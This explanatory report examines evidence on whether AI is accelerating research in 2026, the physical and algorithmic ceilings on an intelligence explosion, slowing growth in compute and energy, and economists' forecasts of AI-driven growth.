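If AI greatly speeds up research, public records of discoveries should show it. METR looked for changes around January 2026 and found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in algorithms. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

In cyber security, the developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 36 security flaws by late June 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025. The encryption software OpenSSL had 39 by early August, up from 6 in 2025. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. This may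 be because attacks lag behind discoveries, but it may also be because many of the newly discovered flaws are less important.

Mathematicians posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January. To judge importance as well as quantity, METR checked long-standing lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026. It called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is stronger now because AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and AI-assisted work has proved the Riemann hypothesis, both Millennium Prize problems.

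The results for algorithms matter most for the prospect of a software-only explosion. METR examined seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of software for solving optimization problems, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The record closest to AI companies' own work is from the nanoGPT contest, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. AI made five of the improvements, but they account for a fairly small share of the total gain. In a contest to train an image-recognition program, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, not an unusually large cut by past standards.

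METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling and suggests several possible causes. People may have spent far more money using AI to find security flaws than to find better algorithms, or AI may be worse at finding algorithms than flaws. AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. Outside researchers may not be using AI's full ability, because Anthropic limits how far its public Claude Fable 5 model will help develop advanced language models. The public record therefore cannot refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the material that Anthropic removed includes the evidence of algorithmic progress that could confirm it.

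### Benchmarks and finished research

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, but people vary widely in how much they use that ability in research. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks because the best models could complete so many of its original ones. The new doubling time is close to the roughly four months Anthropic quoted in June, so the trend is extremely fast but not clearly accelerating further.

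In the same evaluation, models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, and failed to design any useful new tests for METR.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. This gap suggests that the index misses much of what makes research good.

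The models' weaknesses would also matter in AI research. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious fault if an AI had to choose between research proposals. But two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Epoch AI's work also differs from designing and training models. And an AI that falls short of an employee can still save that employee a lot of time. The test is therefore better evidence that full automation had not arrived than that the speed-up was small.

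### One-off or compounding

METR's doubling could be a single jump, a lasting but stable increase, or the start of an explosion, and these look the same at first. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year. The table shows its total gain if it jumps once by 10 points, if its pace doubles and stays there, and if its pace doubles every year.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
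|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Lasting doubling | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Pace doubles every year | 20 | 60 | 140 |

METR has about one year of data since the change. Mowshowitz points out that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no other change in pace. The newer internal models make that explanation less likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They do not show whether the pace will rise again. If the pace is still about double in October 2027, it will not have compounded as fast as in Cotra's extrapolation.

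AI progress can also accelerate because people invent a new method. Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted later results on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently because companies had learned to train reasoning models. They can make that discovery only once, and a compounding process would need further accelerations caused by AI's own growing contribution to research.

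Even if progress only stayed at twice its old pace, AI's contribution would have to be growing. According to Cotra's third step, if AI made researchers ten times as fast and that speedup never grew, progress would fall back towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Detecting compounding would therefore require measuring AI's effect on research directly, as well as the pace of progress.

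The most direct test would randomly assign teams with similar research projects to use either a company's newest model or the previous one. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept this. For the speedup to compound, the newer model would have to help teams find more efficient algorithms sooner, and this advantage would have to grow from one generation to the next. If teams only produced more code, or ran more experiments without better results, the feedback loop would be weakening.

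Another test would be to track when companies first give staff each new internal model. Brinsa describes these dates as some of the most useful METR saw, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. If the intervals shrink while the improvement from each model to the next stays as large, without faster growth in computing power or staff, self-improvement is probably compounding. If companies release models more often but each adds less, they may only be dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

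## How near the limits are and how short the phase would be

Self-improvement cannot accelerate forever, and both believers and skeptics say that limits are near. They can mean very different things by this:

- AI, and technology in general, cannot get much better than it is today. Any explosion would then be small.
- AI could get enormously better, but self-improvement would bring it close to its ceiling within a few years. The explosion would be short and its effects vast.
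- Wherever the ceiling lies, the money, electricity, chips and researchers behind current progress cannot keep growing so fast much past 2030. A breakthrough would then be most likely before that date, and progress would slow if none came.

Published estimates make a low ceiling on AI capabilities unlikely, but they don't show how quickly AI could approach a high one. That speed depends mostly on how short each round of improvement can become. Data from 2026 support the prediction that inputs to AI development will soon grow more slowly, but this doesn't mean a breakthrough has to come before 2030.

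### What could stop AI from improving

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an intelligence explosion. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game if the odds were against it, and it could not predict chaotic systems, such as the weather, far ahead. In tasks like these, more intelligence may soon stop helping.

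Resources set a lower ceiling, because even with the best possible chips and algorithms, an AI limited to the solar system would have the energy of only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Spreading further would be slow.

Today's technologies may have even lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same computing power. AI could exhaust the improvements possible within one of these technologies and then stall until someone found a replacement.

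A lack of training data could hold back particular skills. People leave much of what they know about their work unwritten, so a very intelligent system could still do that work badly. A weakness in the AI that starts the process could also stop the process early. For example, an AI that cannot tell good research ideas from bad ones may be unable to build a successor that can.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence, though people often assume it would continue until it reached them. If explosions can stop early, two that started from different systems might end at different levels.

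Past growth reveals little about the height of a ceiling. In the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling K, capability A follows

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K).

When A is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, a difference far too small to measure in AI. When A is at half the ceiling, its growth rate has halved. If A had been growing tenfold a year, it would take about two years to get from 1% of the ceiling to half of it. Researchers could therefore see steady exponential growth until shortly before it ended.

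### The phases of an explosion

There may also be a limit on how fast AI can improve. Ord thinks it particularly likely that each round of improvement will always take some minimum time, which would also rule out a finite-time singularity. He sketches how an explosion might unfold in that case:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research, and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
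3. The rounds cannot get any shorter. Progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate than before.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth slows and levels off.

If AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, the company has entered the phase in which the growth rate rises. Ord's sketch assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, progress would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

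This kind of explosion never heads for infinity, but it could still transform AI if there is room for many doublings before the ceiling.

### How much better chips could get

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates how much room hardware and software have to improve. For hardware, it compares the energy chips use with the minimum physics allows.

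That minimum comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An arithmetic operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, so the limit is

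3 × 10^20 bits per joule ÷ 10 bits per operation = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so they used about three million times the minimum energy. If efficiency doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades, closing that gap would take 43 years. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient before they reach their own limit. That would take 15 years at the same rate.

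The ceiling could be higher than Landauer's limit suggests, because the limit applies only to computing that erases information. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, would avoid most erasure and could in principle use less energy.

In practice the ceiling could also be much lower. The calculation counts only arithmetic, but chips also spend a lot of energy moving data to and from memory. Circuits that work close to the limit would have to run slowly, and thermal noise would cause more errors. The calculation also leaves out the cost of such chips and the time needed to learn how to make them. It shows that a great deal of improvement is physically possible, but not that engineers will be able to achieve it.

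Companies can also make more chips. AI used about 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. Forethought suggests this share could rise 100-fold and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow 300,000 times as much computing. But this growth would require an enormous amount of construction, so it matters little for a software-only explosion by 2030.

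### How much better algorithms could get

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. They use Cotra's earlier estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations by adulthood, and assume that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take about 10^29. If GPT-6 were as capable as a person, the ratio would be 10^29 ÷ 10^24, or 100,000.

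The human brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study. If the rules for training neural networks efficiently also apply to brains, a brain should be trained on about 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. Brains also cannot use some software techniques, such as reusing one set of connection strengths in many places. The Forethought note, which MacAskill co-wrote, estimates that better data and algorithms could make learning another 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient, for a total of 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12 (a trillion).

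The assumption that GPT-6 took 10^29 operations to train now looks far too high. According to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI may have used more for GPT-6, but if the figure were 10^26, models would need only about 100 times as much computation as people, and the total room for improvement would shrink from a trillionfold to a billionfold.

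The comparison with people has two further weaknesses. It may understate the gap in efficiency, because AI is still worse than people at many things, and a model that could match them at everything might need far more training. It may also overstate the gap, because the figure of 10^24 leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn's brain and gave it a head start over AI.

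The table sets out the estimates.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and other software | a billionfold to a trillionfold |
| More efficient chips of the current kind | 200-fold |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold |
| More chips, with energy from Earth only | 300,000-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant little, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. Even if the number of chips stayed the same, a billionfold gain from software would therefore allow at least one more improvement of that size. A trillionfold gain would allow at least two, though it would not make AI a trillion times as intelligent.

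These numbers could be wrong by several factors of ten and still leave AI a lot of room to improve. AI as a whole would have a low ceiling only if there were some obstacle the numbers don't account for, such as a lack of data for most kinds of work. More plausibly, only some skills have low ceilings, in which case AI would transform some fields far more than others.

### How long the fast phase would last

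Chan and colleagues calculate that AI would be improving ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. Companies would then need only five weeks or so for advances that now take them a year. Reaching that pace would take only 8.5 of the roughly 40 doublings in a trillionfold gain, so most of the room for further gains would remain.

The length of the phase then depends on how short the rounds can get. The table starts from Chan and colleagues' figures, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. It assumes that each round doubles efficiency and that rounds stop getting shorter once they reach the minimum.

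| Minimum length of a round | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 month | 1.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 3 months | 2.7 years | 10.2 years |
| No acceleration (every round takes 4.5 months) | 3.8 years | 15 years |

A trillionfold gain equals 15 years of software progress at the recent pace. An explosion would compress those 15 years into less than two if rounds could become arbitrarily short, but into about ten if each round took as long as a large training run does today. The minimum length of a round matters much less for the first thousandfold gain, which takes between one and a half and three years in every case where progress accelerates. If companies fully automated AI research at the end of 2027, that gain would be complete between mid-2029 and late 2030.

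All these figures assume that the returns to research effort stay the same. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches its limits, though nobody knows when. They also warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, so the models may not apply to the far faster growth of an explosion.

The table also shows how extreme the fastest scenarios are. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about the chance of an explosion that produces about ten years of progress in six months. Ten years at one doubling every 4.5 months is about 27 doublings, so software efficiency would have to double about once a week for half a year, which is too often for companies to train a new model from scratch each time.

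Progress may also never accelerate in this way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can speed up its own development. AI can become more capable and take over more research tasks, or it can become more efficient and do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. A software-only explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for a shortfall in the other. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is right at the threshold. An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations, and the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one happens.

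AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. To count as superintelligence under the project's definition, an AI must surpass the best humans by twice as much as they surpass typical professionals, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

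The model depends heavily on research judgment, or "research taste", because better taste gets more out of each experiment when computing power is scarce. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone is not quite enough for an explosion, because each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In others, the explosion stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies have added more chips.

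A longer phase of progress in other fields could follow a short one in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They calculate that this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Making progress ten times as fast takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620.

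Even in their conservative scenario, in which AI does not accelerate its own progress, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of human researchers. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of technological progress. But they calculate that figure as if research required only thought, and they accept that the need for experiments and equipment would reduce it. They also assume that technology still has centuries of progress left at the 20th-century rate, and there is no calculation like Landauer's for how much remains.

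### Why growth in resources may slow around 2030

Besides the speed of AI progress, another argument for a date near 2030 is based on how long companies can keep increasing the computing power they use to train AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other resources. The computing power used in such runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, 10,000-fold growth would take about six years, so training runs would reach the limit around 2031.

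Inferring a likely date for a breakthrough from slower growth also requires assuming that the chance of a breakthrough depends on the factor by which resources grow. Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute a breakthrough needs, and each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points to the chance that AI companies have enough. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from 2027 to 2030, the chance reaches 40% by the end of 2030. If compute then only doubles each year, each year adds about three points, and the next 40 points take until 2044.

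In December 2025, Lifland forecast an even chance that AI would automate all coding by mid-2032, but a 90% chance only by 2085. A reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog gives slower growth in computing power and human labor as one reason such forecasts stretch so far into the future. Lifland and his colleagues have since moved their dates much earlier, but the reasoning about later years still applies.

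This argument is about when a breakthrough is most likely to come, and it doesn't establish how likely one is. If each tenfold increase added only one percentage point, the chance by 2030 would be 4%, even though a breakthrough would still be far more likely in those years than in the years after.

### What the 2026 figures show

AI companies' spending cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. They are putting an estimated $800 billion a year into data centers, according to Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are expected to make $725 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Four more years of 77% growth would bring the four companies' total to about $7 trillion in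 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US GDP.

Some forecasters already expect slower growth. In November, the chip research company SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* attributes the cut to slower growth in AI companies' revenue, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers. The delayed data centers would need more power than the 5 gigawatts that Horton estimates all US AI data centers had in 2025.

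Electricity may become the tightest limit. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, cites a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would require more electricity than all US customers buy today. Amir (2026) reports in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* that the research company Gartner also expects that access to power, rather than chips, may limit AI by 2030.

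The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth is slower than during a surge in 2023 but shows no sign of stopping.

Companies cannot keep hiring researchers at the current rate either. If a company with 5,000 research staff grew 2.5-fold a year, it would employ almost half a million after five years. But AI could replace human researchers, and then recruitment would matter less and the supply of chips to run the AI would matter more.

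These figures support the view that the main inputs will grow more slowly by the early 2030s, but slower growth would still leave companies with at least as many resources as before. Suppose the computing power they use for research grows 2.5-fold a year until 2030 and then stays the same. They would do more computing in 2031 and 2032 together than in the five years from 2026 to 2030. If every experiment has the same chance of producing a breakthrough, breakthroughs would be more likely in the years after 2030 than in the years before.

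The right way of counting depends on what kind of breakthrough AI needs. If it needs a long series of improvements, each harder to find than the last, the chance of success depends on how many times research effort doubles and is concentrated before growth slows. The number of attempts may matter more if AI needs a single new idea comparable to the transformer, and companies will be able to make far more of them in the 2030s.

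Recent progress has also depended less on larger training runs than the argument implies. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by September 2026. Anthropic gives a figure of under 10^26 for most of its 2026 models, which is less than five times GPT-4's. Other developers may have trained larger models, but Anthropic's were among the best in the world. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms. A limit on the size of training runs might therefore slow progress less than the argument suggests. A shortage of chips could still slow the search for better algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

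AI could still change dramatically soon after 2030 even if no breakthrough comes before then. In February, METR (2026) published a simple model with deliberately conservative assumptions, in which computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. In its median forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. If growth in computing power slows around 2030, these changes would come later, but they would eventually be just as large if the ceiling is as high as the estimates suggest.

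## Whether the economy and society would change within years

Superhuman AI might make the economy grow only slightly faster, or it might bring explosive growth, which economists commonly define as at least 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in less than three years. But when researchers asked economists to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast was about 3.5% growth a year, which doubles output in 20 years. The disagreement is mostly about how much work would still depend on people, and how long companies, regulators and builders would take to adapt.

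### Workers that companies can copy

In standard growth models, output depends on technology, labor and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). An economy can invest part of its output to add capital, but this does not add workers. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, so investment alone cannot sustain growth.

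AI that can do a worker's job removes this limit, because a company can add workers by buying chips. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, which can pay for the next doubling. If technology also improves, each round of investment achieves more than the last. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it alone.

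In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model what happens when AI does only part of the work. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI speeds up research that leads to more and better AI, and in the economic loop, AI raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

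According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

A rough calculation shows how such a low threshold is possible. It uses returns to research effort of about 5 for chips, 1.4 for AI software and 0.3 for the economy as a whole, as estimated from past research. Suppose AI does 13% of all tasks and the supply of AI labor grows by 1%. Research effort rises by 0.13%, and over time:

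- Chips become 0.65% better.
- AI software becomes 0.18% more efficient.
- The economy produces 0.19% more, so it can afford 0.19% more chips.

Together these gains increase the supply of AI labor by 1.02%, slightly more than the initial 1%, so the loop sustains itself. Almost two-thirds of the gain comes from better chips, which is why Davidson and colleagues find that automating chip research matters much more than automating ordinary production.

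When a loop is this close to the threshold, runaway growth in output may take many decades. In a faster scenario, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. On the same rough figures, 1% more AI labor in this scenario would lead to a further 1.7% increase. Even if the returns to software research were only 0.8, too low for a software-only explosion, the further increase would be about 1.1%. Automating a few tasks in other sectors could therefore push a weak software loop over the threshold.

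These results depend on the generous assumption that more AI labor in the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of people in the others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their findings concern what is possible. One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

### From intelligence to industry

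In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the change to come in three stages. The intelligence explosion comes first. AI then speeds up research in other fields, which causes a technology explosion. The new technology includes capable robots, and an industrial explosion begins once they can build factories and more robots.

The technology explosion requires experiments and equipment as well as thought. When MacAskill and Moorhouse give physical inputs a weight of 30% in their model, making progress ten times as fast requires an immediate 80-fold increase in thinking, up from 21.5-fold. They expect AI to supply far more than that, and also to design experiments much more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Progress across all technology could average a century's worth in a decade even if some fields stood still, but patients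 would benefit little if medicine were one of the slow fields.

Their estimate for the industrial explosion starts with what one robot could earn. Working almost around the clock, it could work about five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If that person would earn $50,000 a year, the robot would do work worth $250,000 a year and cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run. At a price of $100,000, about what the best humanoid robots cost in 2025, it would pay for itself in under six months. If owners spent all the profits on more robots, their number would double about twice a year.

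MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a slower case, in which automated factories could double in number in two years if they built only more factories. If they used three-quarters of their capacity for this, their number would grow by 75% every two years, or 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth.

How soon this would transform the economy also depends on how much automated industry exists at the start. If automated factories began as 1% of today's industry and doubled every two and a half years, they would take almost 17 years to equal all of today's industry, or just over three years if they doubled every six months.

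The shorter doubling time is optimistic because each robot would earn less as robots became common. Robots also have to become much more skilled. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of 2025's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

Forethought considers the slower feedback loops more likely to lead to explosive growth than the fast software loop. It estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for building more chips.

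### How a few slow tasks hold back the rest

Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work, 90 on tasks that AI can do and 10 on tasks that only people can do. Every product needs all the tasks in the same proportion, so doing more of one cannot make up for doing less of another. The table shows what happens as AI does its 90 hours of tasks faster.

| Speed of the automated tasks | Hours per product | Output compared with before |
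|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 times |

If people still have to do 10 of every 100 hours of work, output can increase at most tenfold, however fast AI becomes. Reaching that limit would require everyone who did the automated tasks to move to the remaining ones, so the increase will be smaller if those tasks need rare skills or long training.

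Further progress in AI also becomes less valuable. Once the automated tasks are 100 times as fast, doubling their speed adds only 4% to output. In a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which Davidson and colleagues discuss, this effect makes AI-driven growth trail off. As with AI research, though, growth can still be explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

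A tenfold increase in the size of the economy would itself be an enormous change. If it took ten years, growth would average 26% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth. Over 40 years, the average would be 6%. Change could therefore be rapid even with bottlenecks of this kind, but its speed would depend on how quickly people reorganize their work.

Official figures could also understate the change. When a product becomes very cheap, people may spend less on it in total, even if they buy more. Farming once employed a large part of the US workforce, but it became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1% of US output. If AI raised productivity as much in many kinds of office work, GDP might rise slowly even though the work had changed completely.

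### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to affect society through the same slow process. Their argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticizes readers who came to agree with it because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them.

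In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan divides AI development and adoption into four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies build products from them, early adopters try the products, and organizations then restructure their work around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades.

His main example is the electrification of factories. A factory's steam engine drove all its machines through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric power source and left everything else as it was, which did not work well. The large gains came after they realized they could deliver electricity wherever they needed it, and rearranged their factories around the assembly line. This took 40 years, partly because it also required new labor laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

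Narayanan thinks restructuring around AI has not really begun, even in software engineering. He estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would get done only 1.5 times as fast. Engineers still have to work out what customers need and take responsibility for the finished program.

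Poor reliability also slows adoption. An agent that completes 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, because a company can assign it only those. It is much less useful if it might fail at any task without warning. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

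Even useful features can spread slowly. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on any given day.

Some delays exist to protect people. Narayanan points out that testing a new treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Official procedures add to the wait. In 2020, a key US meeting on authorizing Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because regulators have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, building a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years, not counting permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

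MacAskill and Moorhouse think competition would break down many of these barriers. If one country waived its permit rules and grew explosively, others would come under great economic and military pressure to follow. But large benefits don't always overcome resistance. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions opposition to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers.

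Electricity may be too pessimistic a guide to AI. Companies can start using software without rewiring a building, and AI could help them redesign their work. New companies could also organize themselves around AI from the start. These advantages could make adoption take considerably less than the 40 years electricity took, but they do less to speed up medical trials, construction and lawmaking.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has become more cautious. In the O'Reilly conversation, Narayanan said he did not expect it to be an exception to the usual pattern. In July 2026 he said the framework held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, which self-improvement might cause. He still finds it "a little bit silly" to assume that superintelligence would follow automatically, and says no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

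In their November statement, Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. They see the obstacles as changeable, and want to study how much drug testing could move to computer simulations and how regulators could reform.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than the essay's framework allows for. The two sides are partly describing different technologies. The essay's evidence comes from tools that people had to learn to use, while a superintelligent system might manage a company's reorganization itself, if its owners and the law allowed it to.

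### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry workers, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

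Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and it outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely companies use it.

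Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. Economists thought the most likely scenario, at 47%, was a "moderate" one in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. The table shows economists' median forecasts if the rapid scenario comes true, with growth rates averaged over five years.

| | Recent figure | Rapid scenario, around 2030 | Rapid scenario, around 2050 |
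|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Annual productivity growth | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | about 59% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

The productivity measure is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The other groups expected somewhat faster GDP growth by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecasts were 4% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for the two groups of AI experts combined. Without assuming any scenario, economists expected growth of 2.5% in both periods.

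Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement came more from different views of how AI would affect the economy than from different views of how fast AI would improve. Better evidence on AI progress would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### Why 3.5% and not 30%

In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also expected trade wars, an aging population and lower immigration to offset some of the gains. They expected shortages of energy, chips and data centers to limit the amount of AI that companies could run. Some thought large numbers of people leaving work would itself reduce output. Others noted that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth.

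These reasons are more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. By 2050, companies in the rapid scenario would have had 20 years to adopt AI and robots that could do most work as cheaply as people. Growth would stay near 3.5% only if some essential tasks remained hard to automate for decades, or if laws and shortages kept companies from using most of what AI could do. The lack of any precedent is limited evidence because no earlier economy could copy its workers, although every earlier boom did run into some limit.

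MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecasts are much higher than these. In their model, productivity normally grows by about 1.25% a year, so a century of progress in a decade means growth of about 12.5% a year. That is five times what the economists forecast for around 2050 in the rapid scenario.

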